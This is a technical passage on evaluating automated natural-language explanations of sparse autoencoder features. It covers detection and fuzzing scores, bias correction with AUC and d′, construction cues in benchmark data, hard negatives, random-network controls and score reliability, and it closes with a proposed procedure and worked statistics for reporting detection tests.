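An explanation can fail to tell two features apart without covering too much text. Suppose features *f* and *g* are each active on 1,000 passages, 990 of which are the same, and "plural nouns" fits all 1,010 passages that activate either. As an explanation of *f*, "plural nouns" has a precision of 99%, so it is hardly too broad. But it can't distinguish the ten passages that activate only *f* from the ten that activate only *g*, so its discrimination score is 0.5. Conversely, if the closest neighbours of the "stop" feature respond to "start" and "pause", the explanation "the word 'stop'" separates the feature from them perfectly, even though 90% of the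 passages that fit the explanation don't activate the feature.

McCann's alternative, which takes less compute, divides an explanation's detection score by the number of features with the same label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. This method seems too crude, because the penalty disappears if an explainer writes "nouns in the plural" instead, and an accurate label loses half its score when one feature in another layer shares it.

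### Rules that never read the explanation

Even well-chosen negatives don't help if other cues let the scorer identify them without the explanation. Chen tested public scoring data for such cues without using the explanation or the text, applying rules based only on how the software constructed the examples, such as how many tokens are marked and where.

In Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs, the number of marked tokens is a strong cue to whether an example is activating. In an activating example, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 of the example's maximum. In a non-activating example, it marks *n* random tokens, where *n* is the average number of active tokens in the activating examples, rounded up. Many active tokens fall below the 0.3 cutoff, so *n* is usually higher than the number of marks in an activating example. On GPT-2 features, non-activating examples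 had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9.

Under Chen's count rule, the answer is no if an example has exactly *n* marks and yes otherwise. On 1,001 runs covering 500 random GPT-2 features, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that scored the same runs. On 27 runs for Gemma-2-2B, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.981 and the language models' was 0.794.

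The count rule requires *n*, which the scorers were not given. Chen therefore tried another rule, under which the answer is yes if an example has fewer marks than the most-marked example in the run. It reached 0.905 on the GPT-2 runs. Because Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, it was then tested on 500 new features in a preregistered test, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On the Gemma runs, the difference was too uncertain to show which did better.

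Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring software. The software reproduced the stored order of the examples in all 2,030 runs, which supports the reconstruction. However, nobody outside Neuronpedia can confirm which version of the software Neuronpedia used.

Other tests have different cues. Neuronpedia's stored GPT-2 passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the activating ones the strongest activation is on the ninth token, which is the middle one. Predicting activity only on that token gives an average correlation of 0.732 in a simulation test. OpenAI's older simulation data lists each neuron's five top-activating sequences first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere gives a correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations, made without information about the order, averaged 0.160.

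A detection test shows the passages without marks, so the scorer can't use rules based on them. Chen's detection test on 50 features gave a mean AUC of 0.893 with the real explanations and 0.499 with shuffled ones, so the scorer was not exploiting any other cue. A detection test could still introduce such a cue if its hard negatives came from a different source than the activating passages or differed from them in length.

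### Why correcting the criterion doesn't remove a cue

The count rule labels about 94% of the activating examples as activating, and none of the others, so it is extremely sensitive by any of the usual measures. *d′* and AUC correct for where the scorer places its criterion, but a construction cue changes the evidence the scorer uses. The cue separates the distributions of evidence for activating and non-activating examples, just as a better explanation would, so *d′*, AUC and precision all rise. The scorer's answers don't show whether the cue or the explanation caused the rise.

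The cue has to be removed from the examples. Chen proves a limit on what any rule can achieve from the marks alone. Let *P*₊ be the distribution of marks on activating examples and *P*₋ the distribution on non-activating ones. The best possible balanced accuracy is

½[1 + TV(*P*₊, *P*₋)],

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Here, the outcome "some number of marks other than *n*" has a probability of about 0.94 for activating examples and 0 for the others. The difference is 0.94, so a rule can reach at least 0.97. If the two distributions are identical, the distance is 0 and every such rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

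Chen gave each non-activating example the marks of an activating example of the same length, which made the marks in the two groups nearly identical. The count rule's balanced accuracy dropped from 0.969 to 0.499, and that of a rule that outputs yes when the middle token is marked dropped from 0.979 to 0.494. Llama 3.1 70B's changed by only −0.001, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.003, and Gemma 3 27B's improved by 0.028. If either language model had been relying on these cues, its accuracy should have dropped too.

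So the cue was available, but Llama doesn't seem to have used it. A balanced accuracy of 0.838 on these runs is not by itself evidence for an explanation, since a rule that doesn't use the explanation can score higher. As Chen says, the results don't show that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong.

Chen tested whether the cue had distorted the rankings. For 49 features, one scorer's simulation scores on the stored passages had a rank correlation of 0.732 with its scores on natural passages and 0.512 with the scores of the middle-token rule. By criteria fixed in advance, this did not show a distortion. But the test may not be able to detect one. When Chen planted a cue in half of the features, the test didn't flag it in any of 200 trials, partly because the planted cue hardly changed the ranking.

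The second test used two Gemma autoencoders with published median fuzzing scores of 0.76 and 0.73. Matching the marks changed the gap between them by only 0.004 when Llama rescored them. But Llama did not reproduce the published order with either set of marks, so this is weak evidence about what produced the original gap. Chen recommends that researchers report the score of the best explanation-free rule next to every score, so that readers can at least see how much of the score needs an explanation.

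### What a test loses when every negative is hard

Hard negatives make up a tiny part of natural text, so a test that uses only hard negatives gives a false-alarm rate that doesn't apply to most text. Suppose a feature is active on 0.1% of passages, and hard negatives make up 0.1% of the rest. The scorer has a hit rate of 90%, with false alarms on 30% of the hard negatives and 0.01% of the other non-activating passages. Its false-alarm rate on natural text is then 0.04%, which gives a precision of 69%. Using the 30% rate in Bayes' rule instead would give a precision of 0.3%, and a useful explanation might be discarded. To avoid this mistake, the test needs to include both kinds of non-activating passage, so that they can be reweighted to match natural text.

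Hard negatives also can't distinguish explanations that are slightly too broad from ones that are far too broad. If every negative contains the word "stop", the explanations "the word 'stop'" and "any English verb" both produce false alarms on nearly all of them. A few random passages would separate the two, since most contain a verb and hardly any contain "stop".

Explanations must be scored on the same negatives to be compared. If a researcher picks passages that fit explanation A but don't activate the feature, A will do badly on them by design, while a scorer using a quite different but equally poor explanation B may correctly reject them all. It is fairer to choose negatives for their resemblance to the activating passages, before looking at either explanation.

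Comparing autoencoders fairly is harder. A larger autoencoder usually has more features close to any given feature, so passages taken from that feature's nearest neighbours tend to be more difficult. The larger autoencoder's explanations could then score lower than a smaller one's even if both sets describe their features equally well. Random negatives don't have this problem, and hard negatives chosen by embedding similarity from a shared pool of text would reduce it.

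## Do better explanations get higher scores?

To test whether better explanations get higher scores, researchers need cases where they already know which explanations are good. They know this best for neurons trained to detect a particular thing and for artificial features defined by a written rule. Human ratings are a less precise standard. Untrained networks provide a different check, because a score meant to measure what a network has learned should be low for a network that has learned nothing.

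### Neurons with a known function

The last layer of an image classifier has one neuron per class, so the correct explanation of the goldfish neuron is "goldfish". Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known functions like this one to compare 17 measures. They paired every neuron with every explanation on a list that included the correct ones. With each measure, they scored all the pairs and ranked them together. A better measure ranks the correct pairs closer to the top.

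They summarised each ranking by its precision-recall area, with correct pairs in place of activating passages. The area is 1 if every correct pair outranks every incorrect one, and close to 0 for a random ranking, because few pairs are correct. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 explanations, only 1,000 of the million pairs are correct. If just 1,000 incorrect pairs ranked above all the correct ones, the area would drop to 0.31.

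| Measure | Area under the precision-recall curve | Average rank among the 17 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.6 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 2.3 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.84 | 3.9 |
| F1 and intersection over union | 0.81 | 6.7 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 7.3 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 11.0 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 | 10.8 |
| Hit rate | 0.67 | 11.3 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 0.66 | 10.7 |

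These are averages over several settings, with both image and language models. The paper gives the number of settings as ten in one place and eight in another, but the average ranks are all multiples of 0.1, which fits ten. The measures that passed the Missing and Extra Labels Tests ranked highest. The choice of inputs also mattered. Calculating the correlation on top-and-random samples worsened the average by 0.22, about twice as much as replacing correlation with AUC did.

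AUC could rank low here and still usually pick the correct explanation for a neuron. Suppose a measure gives one neuron's correct explanation 0.95 and its best rival 0.90, and gives another neuron's correct explanation 0.85 and its best rival 0.70. The correct explanation scores higher for both neurons, but when all four scores are ranked together, the rival at 0.90 comes above the correct explanation at 0.85, and the area under the precision-recall curve is only 0.83. AUC may be especially prone to this, because an explanation of a rare concept can be far too broad and still have an AUC above 0.99.

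The comparison also doesn't show that AUC benefits from being criterion-free. Where the labels came from an annotated dataset, no scorer read the explanations, so there was no response bias to remove. Correlation had a different advantage because it uses the strength of each activation, while balanced accuracy needs a cutoff above which a neuron counts as active. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that measures with a cutoff did somewhat worse because the cutoff discards information and no single cutoff suits every neuron.

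### Features built to a rule

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* uses 80 synthetic features to show what a score can miss when it doesn't account for activation strength. Each feature has three levels of activation: high, middle and zero. For example, a feature might be strongest on "furious", weaker on "annoyed" and inactive on "calm". The correct explanation gives that order. The reversed explanation has the same form and a similar length, but swaps the high and middle levels.

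Each scoring method tested the correct explanation and the reversed one on the same 18 sets of three passages, one per level. In the paper's own method, the scorer puts the three passages in order of strength, and the score is the share of sets it orders perfectly. This method scored the correct explanation above the reversed one for all 80 features. Predicting strength in fixed bins did so for 67 features, and the yes-or-no methods, including a version of fuzzing, did so for at most 22.

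Many of the remaining cases were ties, as one would expect when two explanations match on where a feature is active. If a tie counts as half a win, a method that doesn't distinguish the explanations should get about 0.5. Calculated from the differences the paper reports, the rates were 0.58 for detection, 0.31 for another yes-or-no method and 0.24 for the version of fuzzing. In the fuzzing test, the reversed explanation won for 41 more features than the correct one. The cause isn't clear, but scorers may have rejected passages whose cue the explanation described as weaker, and done so more often with one wording than with the other.

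Calculating AUC from ratings in the usual way would not separate the two explanations. The usual AUC compares active passages with inactive ones, and under both explanations, "furious" and "annoyed" rank above "calm". AUC would separate the explanations only if the strongly activating passages were the positives and the weakly activating ones the negatives.

The two explanations in the experiment disagree only about strength, so the design favors the ranking method. It doesn't show that ranking is better at catching an explanation that is too broad. But strength can matter for real features. On two autoencoders, the ranking method scored the dominant features, the quarter that contributes most to total activation, 12 and 10 percentage points below the rest. A yes-or-no test on the same features showed almost no difference. Nobody knows the right answer for these features, and the paper picked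 these two autoencoders because the ranking method showed a gap on them.

### Human ratings

In 2024, Paulo and colleagues compared their scores for explanations with human ratings. People rated how well 81 explanations fitted 700 passages, on a scale from 1 (unrelated to the text) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). Each explanation's rating was averaged over at least five passages. The Spearman correlation with human ratings, which compares rank orders, was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

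These differences are small for a sample of 81. A correlation of 0.59 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, which includes the figure for fuzzing.

Two methods that need less compute agreed with people much less. Surprisal scoring measures how much more an explanation helps a language model predict the words of a passage than a stock phrase does. Embedding scoring uses an embedding model to measure how similar the explanation and the passage are in meaning. Both produce graded evidence and report an AUC, so neither has a criterion that could bias it, but their correlations with human ratings were only 0.34 and 0.32.

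One feature shows how embedding scoring goes wrong. The feature's explanation was about logical operators and conjunctions, and the feature was active on "plus" in a sentence about installation costs. A simulator given the explanation correctly picked out "plus", and the explanation scored 0.73 on simulation. But the sentence as a whole has little in common with a description of logical operators, and the embedding score was 0.43, worse than guessing. AUC removes the effect of the criterion, but it can't correct for embedding similarity being poor evidence of whether the feature is active.

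The human ratings are an imperfect standard too. The wording of the scale suggests that people saw passages on which the feature was active. If so, the ratings resemble a hit rate. "The word 'stop'" would get the top rating on every passage that activates the "stop" feature from earlier, and raters would not see the passages about bus stops, where the feature is inactive. Detection penalises false alarms, so it ought to disagree with such ratings when an explanation is too broad. Fuzzing may have done better partly because its scorer judges particular tokens, as the raters did.

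### Networks that have learned nothing

Wrong explanations get low scores, which is the easiest thing to check. Paulo and colleagues report a median detection score of 0.51 for random explanations and 0.74 for real ones in their standard set-up. The median was 0.54 for explanations of an untrained autoencoder's features.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried a harder case. They trained the autoencoders as usual, but on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same average size and spread as the original weights. In another, they kept only the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. In a third, they used the model as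 it was before training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token gave the model a different input each time it occurred.

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 features. On the largest model, the AUC for fuzzing was similar for the trained and randomised versions at every layer tested, while the control's AUC was close to chance. The gap between versions was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues found similar overlaps for detection.

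Response bias is unlikely to account for the randomised model's scores, because they are probably right. A randomised model still gives every occurrence of "stop" the same embedding, so traces of the word survive in the model's state, and an autoencoder can learn a feature that is active only on "stop". "The word 'stop'" is then a perfect explanation, and a scorer that applies it faithfully has a hit rate of 100% and no false alarms, so the AUC should be 1. In the control, the word has no fixed embedding, so such a feature has nothing to detect.

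A simple model shows how this structure can survive random layers. Suppose the input *x* is a mixture *Dz*, where *z* is a list of mostly zeros that records which concepts are present. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*,

which is a mixture of the same list *z* in new directions, so an autoencoder still has something sparse to find. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more in language models.

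The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

−Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ,

where *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way, which suggests that their features mostly respond to one token or a few.

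AUC therefore measures how well a short text predicts when a feature is active. An explanation can score high even if the feature reflects nothing the model learned. This hardly matters when comparing explanations of the same feature, but it matters a great deal when citing a high average score as evidence that an autoencoder has found learned concepts. Heap and colleagues recommend always reporting the score for a randomised model alongside the trained model's. They tested only one family of models, and they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in randomised ones.

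### Whether the same feature gets the same score twice

A score can't track quality if it changes whenever someone repeats the test. van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = *σ*²(between features) / [*σ*²(between features) + *σ*²(within features)],

which is close to 0 if changes in the procedure swamp the differences between features. The table gives their results for detection.

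| What they changed | ICC, Pythia-160M | ICC, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of activating passages | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Low agreement between bodies of text is not always a fault, because a feature for programming code may be harder to explain on Wikipedia. That reason doesn't apply to low agreement between random draws from the same text. The type of autoencoder accounted for about 1% of the variation in detection scores on Pythia and 11% or 15% on Apertus (the paper gives both figures), while the body of text accounted for roughly half or more on each model.

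The detection score was already an AUC, but it still depended on the scorer's criterion for answering 1. The scorer answered 1 or 0 for each of ten activating and ten random passages, and the AUC of binary answers equals balanced accuracy. Changing one answer moves the score by 0.05.

That is about the size of the noise. On Pythia, detection scores within a single draw had a standard deviation of about 0.055 across features. With an ICC of 0.18, this implies a standard deviation of only 0.023 for stable differences between features and 0.05 for noise. The stable differences were smaller than the change in score from a single answer. A set of features with a wider range of scores would have a higher ICC even with the same noise.

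Averaging over several draws helps, but slowly. The ICC of an average over *n* draws is

*n* × ICC / [1 + (*n* − 1) × ICC].

To reach 0.75, which the paper counts as good, a researcher would need 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus.

van der Ben and colleagues used one scorer throughout. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports a small experiment that crossed two explainers with two scorers on six autoencoders, using the ranking method. The dominant features scored lower than the rest in all four combinations, but the size of the gap varied almost sixfold. It was 11 percentage points when Mistral-7B both explained and scored, 19 when GPT-5.6 Sol did both, and only 3 or 4 when one model scored the other's explanations. Adding a fixed effect for each explainer to a fixed effect for each scorer can't produce this pattern. Perhaps a model reads its own explanations differently from another model's,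 though six autoencoders are too few to be sure.

### Picking out the intruder

A low score may also mean that the feature has no clear pattern to explain. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test for this by leaving the explanation out. They show a person or a language model five passages and ask which one is the intruder. Four of the passages activate the feature at a similar strength, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

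The researchers did the human part of the test themselves, on 56 features of a small language model. They were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the four passages came from the top tenth of a feature's activations. One feature in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the features much as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85.

Intruder detection helps separate a bad explanation from a bad feature. If people can easily spot the intruder but the detection score is low, the feature has a pattern that the explanation fails to convey. If human accuracy and the detection score are both low, a better explainer may not help. Across the 56 features, human accuracy on the intruder task correlated with the F1 scores for detection (0.50) and fuzzing (0.69). Fuzzing and the intruder task both use marked tokens, which may partly explain the closer match. The intruder's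 marks fall on random tokens, so they could also reveal which example is the intruder, like the construction cues that Chen found.

The task is a forced choice, so it involves no criterion for saying yes, but the judge still needs some idea of what makes a passage the odd one out. In one variation, all five passages activated the feature and the intruder differed only in strength. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak intruder among strong passages up to 51% of the time, but it found a strong intruder among weak passages only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This may be because the model picks the passage that fits the shared pattern least, and a strongly activating passage fits it best.

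### Which errors a bias correction can mend

Correcting for the criterion can fix only the errors that arise when the scorer turns its ranking of the passages into yes or no answers. If one scorer is stricter than another, or a vague explanation makes every passage look like a slightly better match, computing AUC from graded answers removes the resulting difference in scores.

Other errors come from the evidence or the choice of passages, and fixing them requires a better scorer, harder negatives or more passages. For single-token features in a random network, there may be nothing to fix except a mistaken conclusion about what the model has learned.

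None of these studies varied the scorer's criterion while holding the explanations fixed, so they provide no direct evidence that criterion-free measures track quality better than balanced accuracy does. The support for correcting bias comes from the theory and from experiments with other tasks.

How much the correction matters depends on what the scores are for. Choosing the ten best-explained features relies on individual scores, where noise of 0.05 can be larger than the real differences, so scoring more passages would probably help more than using a better measure. Comparing two explainers relies on averages over many features. Averaging over 250 features reduces independent noise of 0.05 to about 0.003, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all the features share. In the earlier example with a *d′* of 1.90, moving from a neutral criterion to that of explanation A lowered balanced accuracy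 by 5.5 percentage points. If one explainer's vaguer style caused that shift for every feature, the other explainer would look clearly better on average, even if a scorer could tell the passages apart equally well with either one's explanations.

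## How would a detection test that corrects for bias be run and reported?

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warned that over-broad explanations have good recall but poor precision, and that the problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and their features become rarer. The paper measured precision only for explanations written as word patterns, which a program can match against any amount of text. It left for future work a practical way to estimate the precision of plain-English explanations.

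A detection test can both provide that estimate and correct for the scorer's criterion. Most of its parts already exist in separate studies. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* comes closest to the full test, but it reports only AUC and doesn't combine its random and hard negatives into a false-alarm rate for natural text.

### The procedure

1. Fix what counts as active, and count how often it happens. Gerasimov and colleagues count a passage as activating if the feature is above zero on any token. With such a rule, a researcher can run the model over a large body of text and record the share of passages that activate the feature, without using the scorer. Rules of this kind are standard. Printing the base rate next to every detection score is a proposal.
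2. Sample activating passages from the whole range of activation. This is published practice. The massive-activations study takes up to 50, spread over the four quarters of the feature's nonzero activations, from different articles than the ones it shows the explainer.
3. Sort the non-activating passages into hard and easy ones, and draw at random from each group. Hard negatives are published practice too: the massive-activations study uses passages on which a similar feature is active, and Ma and colleagues look for similar sentences. The proposal is to treat the two groups as strata, which don't overlap and together cover all non-activating text, and to record how much of the text each one makes up.
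4. Show the scorer one passage per prompt, as the massive-activations study does, because other passages in the prompt can change its answer.
5. Record a graded answer. The same study uses the log odds *L* = ln[P(Yes)/P(No)], combining the different ways of writing each word. A researcher who also needs yes-or-no answers can count every *L* above a stated cutoff, such as zero, as a yes.
6. Repeat the test with shuffled explanations. Chen does this and compares the scores. Keeping the yes rates as well, to measure the scorer's habits, is a proposal.
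7. Compute AUC for each stratum, the hit and false-alarm rates at the cutoff, and the precision they imply on natural text. AUC by type of negative is published. Weighting the strata to get precision is a proposal, although Oikarinen and colleagues apply similar weights to samples of images.

### Preparing the passages

The third step needs a rule for "hard" that applies to every passage, such as "one of the ten most similar features is active here", so that a program can count how much of the non-activating text is hard. If the researcher takes the 50 passages that most resemble the activating ones, the false-alarm rate describes only those 50, and no weight can turn it into a rate for a larger group. Randomly drawn negatives will include a few hard ones, which the researcher has to move to the hard stratum before weighting.

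Activating passages can also need weights, depending on how they are sampled. Drawing equal numbers from each quartile of activation strength represents natural text fairly well, because each quartile holds about the same share of cases. Drawing equal numbers from strength ranges of equal width would overrepresent strong activations, which are usually rarer than weak ones.

Many language models expect a special marker at the beginning of a text, and a researcher who omits it could label many passages wrongly. When Chen recomputed activations on stored passages without the marker, the median correlation with the stored values was only 0.082, compared with 0.978 with it. Chen also found that simulation scores were 0.084 higher on 17-token passages than on 64-token ones, while centring the passage on the peak activation made almost no difference. Passage length should therefore be the same for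 activating and non-activating passages, and for any features or autoencoders being compared.

Testing explanations of rare features takes a lot of text. Van der Ben and colleagues sampled 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each body of text, which would contain about ten activating passages for a feature with a base rate of 0.1%. Requiring ten activating examples removed 51% of their features on one model, leaving the more frequent ones. At that base rate, a million passages would contain about 1,000 activating ones, enough to estimate the base rate to within about 6% of its value if the passages are independent.

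### One feature worked through

Suppose a feature is active on 0.1% of passages, and the scorer says yes to 85% of those. Hard negatives make up 1% of the non-activating text and have a false-alarm rate of 0.30. The other 99% is easy, with a false-alarm rate of 0.001. In a million passages of natural text, we would expect these answers:

| | Passages | Share given a yes | Yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|
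| Activating | 1,000 | 0.85 | 850 |
| Non-activating, hard | 9,990 | 0.30 | 2,997 |
| Non-activating, easy | 989,010 | 0.001 | 989 |

If *W* is a stratum's share of the non-activating text, the false-alarm rate on natural text is the weighted sum

*F* = *W*_hard × *F*_hard + *W*_easy × *F*_easy = 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.004.

Of the 4,836 yes answers, 850 are correct, so precision is 0.18. Three quarters of the false alarms come from the hard 1% of the text. Using only the false-alarm rate on easy text in Bayes' rule would give a precision of 0.46.

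If the evidence for each group follows a bell curve of the same width, these rates correspond to an AUC of 0.998 against easy negatives and 0.87 against hard ones. Against negatives drawn at random from all non-activating text, the AUC is 0.997, even though more than four in five of the passages the scorer flags don't activate the feature. A sample of 50 random negatives has a 61% chance of containing no hard ones.

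The criterion, *c*, also depends on the stratum. With the same cutoff, *c* is +1.03 against easy negatives, which suggests a bias toward no, and −0.26 against hard ones, which suggests a slight bias toward yes. The values differ because the neutral point moves when the negatives change. A value of *c* therefore means little unless the researcher says which negatives it refers to.

Log odds also let experimenters choose another cutoff without querying the scorer again. Under the same bell-curve assumption, raising the cutoff by one standard deviation lowers the hit rate from 0.85 to 0.51 and raises precision from 0.18 to 0.44. Someone who wants a few reliable examples might prefer the higher cutoff, but it would not suit a search for every dangerous request. Experimenters should choose the cutoff on one set of passages and test it on another, or the measured precision will be too high.

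### How many negatives are enough?

The 3/*n* limit given earlier is the false-alarm rate *F* at which the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* passages, (1 − *F*)ⁿ, falls to 5%. With 50 passages, the limit is about 6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 passages without a false alarm.

For the worked feature, suppose the researcher tests only 50 easy negatives and sees no false alarms. Even if the hit rate and the hard false-alarm rate were known exactly, precision could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. Testing more hard negatives would not narrow this range much, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the easy negatives.

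A larger test might use 200 hard and 3,000 easy negatives. The standard error of the weighted false-alarm rate is

√[*W*_hard² *F*_hard(1 − *F*_hard)/*n*_hard + *W*_easy² *F*_easy(1 − *F*_easy)/*n*_easy],

which comes to 0.00066. That gives a rough 95% interval of 0.0027 to 0.0053 for *F* and 0.14 to 0.24 for precision, ignoring uncertainty in the hit rate. A plain random sample would need about 9,200 negatives to do as well. Sampling by strata helps, but it doesn't remove the need for thousands of passages.

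The usual interval for a proportion fails when the observed rate is 0 or 1, because its width shrinks to zero. Gerasimov and colleagues also report the Wilson interval, which they note is typically better calibrated near those extremes. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7% for no false alarms in 50, and from 77% to 91% for 85 hits in 100. (The 6% above is a one-sided limit.)

### Intervals for AUC

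DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published a standard method for AUC in 1988. For each activating passage, calculate the share of non-activating passages that have less evidence, counting ties as half. For each non-activating passage, calculate the share of activating passages that have more. Both lists average to the AUC. If their variances are *S*₊ and *S*₋, and there are *m* activating and *n* non-activating passages, the standard error is

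√(*S*₊/*m* + *S*₋/*n*).

In the earlier example with ratings from 1 to 4 for 50 passages of each kind, the AUC was 0.86. The variances are 0.039 and 0.027, so the standard error is 0.037 and the 95% interval is about 0.79 to 0.93. Many differences between explanations are smaller than that.

When two explanations of one feature are scored on the same passages, their errors are correlated, since a confusing passage tends to hurt both. DeLong's method accounts for this and usually gives a narrower interval for the difference than two separate intervals would suggest. A bootstrap also accounts for it by repeatedly drawing passages with replacement and recalculating both AUCs on each draw. It should resample within each stratum so that the mix of strata stays fixed. Neither method helps if the AUC is exactly 1, because both then return an interval of zero width.

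For averages over many features, the units to resample are the features. The massive-activations study drew 2,000 bootstrap samples of features to test whether its change to the autoencoder raised AUC on random negatives. For GPT-2's most important features, the gain was 0.257 (95% interval 0.196 to 0.313) when Qwen wrote the explanations and Mistral scored them. With the roles reversed, it was 0.049 (0.008 to 0.092). The intervals don't overlap, even though the features came from the same autoencoders. Resampling features doesn't account for the choice of language models, so an interval from one explainer and one scorer is too narrow to support a claim about explanations in general.

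### Pooling across features

A multilevel model can estimate the average and the individual features together. One version for yes-or-no answers is

*z*(P(yes)) = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ × hard + *g*ᵢ × active,

where "hard" is 1 for a hard negative and 0 otherwise, and "active" is 1 for an activating passage and 0 otherwise. For feature *i*, *a*ᵢ is *z* of the false-alarm rate on easy negatives, *g*ᵢ is *d′* against easy negatives, and *g*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ is *d′* against hard ones. For the worked feature, *a* is −3.09, *b* is 2.57 and *g* is 4.13, so *d′* against hard negatives is 1.56.

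The model assumes that the values for different features come from a common distribution and estimates its mean and spread from all the answers. This pulls each feature's estimate toward the average, more strongly when the feature has few passages. It also avoids the corrections that *d′* needs when a rate is 0 or 1. Adding terms for the explainer, the scorer and the draw of passages shows how much each affects the results. A version that takes *L* as the outcome, with a separate spread for activating passages, gives *d*ₐ instead of *d′*.

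van der Ben and colleagues fitted a random-effects model, which works on the same principle, to finished scores. Fitting one to the individual answers is a proposal. Their results show how strong the pull toward the average can be. With an intraclass correlation of 0.18 between draws on Pythia and mean detection scores of around 0.67, a feature that scored 0.80 on one draw would be expected to score about 0.67 + 0.18 × 0.13 = 0.69 on the next.

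### Asking the scorer to choose between two

A researcher can avoid the yes-or-no criterion by showing the scorer two examples and asking which one activates the feature more. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, built a benchmark of this kind for image models. They used two image encoders and four collections of photographs: two of birds, one of cars and one of general objects. For each of the eight combinations of encoder and collection, they tested 1,000 features, using five pairs of images per feature.

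The two images in a pair are more similar overall than 99% of random pairs, but one activates the feature strongly and the other less than 15% as much. GPT-5.6 Terra read an explanation and answered A or B. With text explanations, it chose correctly in 59% to 74% of pairs, depending on the combination, where guessing would give 50%. When it saw the strongly activating images, with the active regions marked, instead of a text based on such images, accuracy rose in all eight combinations, by 0.6 to 5.9 percentage points. The explainer's text evidently leaves out some of what the images show.

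The share of correct choices is an AUC for pairs selected this way, so a scorer that says yes too readily gains nothing. But it can't be converted into precision. The worked feature would score 99.7% on random pairs and 87% on pairs with a hard negative, and neither figure gives the number of false alarms to expect in natural text. The scorer also can't answer that neither example fits. In Gu and colleagues' pairs, the weaker image may activate the feature slightly, so the benchmark tests relative activation strength rather than whether the feature is active.

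Forced choice can also introduce a preference for A or B. Suppose *d′* is 1, so an impartial scorer is right 76% of the time. A scorer with a strong preference for A might be right 92% of the time when A is correct and 50% when B is, an average of only 71%. Gu and colleagues' description of the benchmark doesn't mention showing each pair in both orders. Doing so would allow a correction, under the same bell-curve assumptions as before:

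*d′* = [*z*(share correct when A is right) + *z*(share correct when B is right)]/√2.

In the example, this gives (1.41 + 0)/√2 = 1, the true value. With log odds for A over B, subtracting the result for one order from the result for the other is simpler, because a constant preference for A cancels.

Five pairs are too few to judge a single feature. A guesser gets all five right once in 32 attempts, so about 31 of 1,000 features would have perfect scores by luck. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts molecular structures, used 24 to 54 trials per feature in an intruder test. It counts a feature as interpretable if accuracy is at least 50%, compared with 20% for guessing. Even with 24 trials, a guesser would reach 50% at most once in 1,000 attempts. In a test with two choices, keeping lucky passes that rare requires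 20 correct answers out of 24.

Graded answers also use prompts more efficiently. Scoring 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages separately takes 100 prompts and allows 2,500 comparisons, although these are not independent, while forced choice needs a new prompt for every pair. Forced choice makes most sense when the scorer gives poor graded answers, or when only the order of two similar examples matters.

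### What to report

The table lists results a paper could report, either for each feature or as averages with intervals. It uses the worked feature as an example. The AUC values assume equal-width bell curves, and the shuffled results are invented.

| Result | Worked feature |
|---|---|
| Base rate in natural text | 0.1% |
| Share of non-activating text that is hard | 1% |
| AUC or *d*ₐ, hard negatives | AUC 0.87 |
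| AUC or *d*ₐ, easy negatives | AUC 0.998 |
| Criterion *c*, hard and easy negatives | −0.26 and +1.03 |
| Hit rate | 0.85 |
| False-alarm rate, hard and easy negatives | 0.30 and 0.001 |
| Precision at the natural base rate | 0.18 |
| Precision at a reference base rate of 0.2% | 0.30 |
| Shuffled explanations | AUC 0.50; yes to 1 of 300 passages |

Two explanations of one feature should be compared by the difference in their AUC or *d*ₐ on the same hard negatives, with a paired interval. The base rate is the same for both explanations, and easy negatives will often give both a score near 1.

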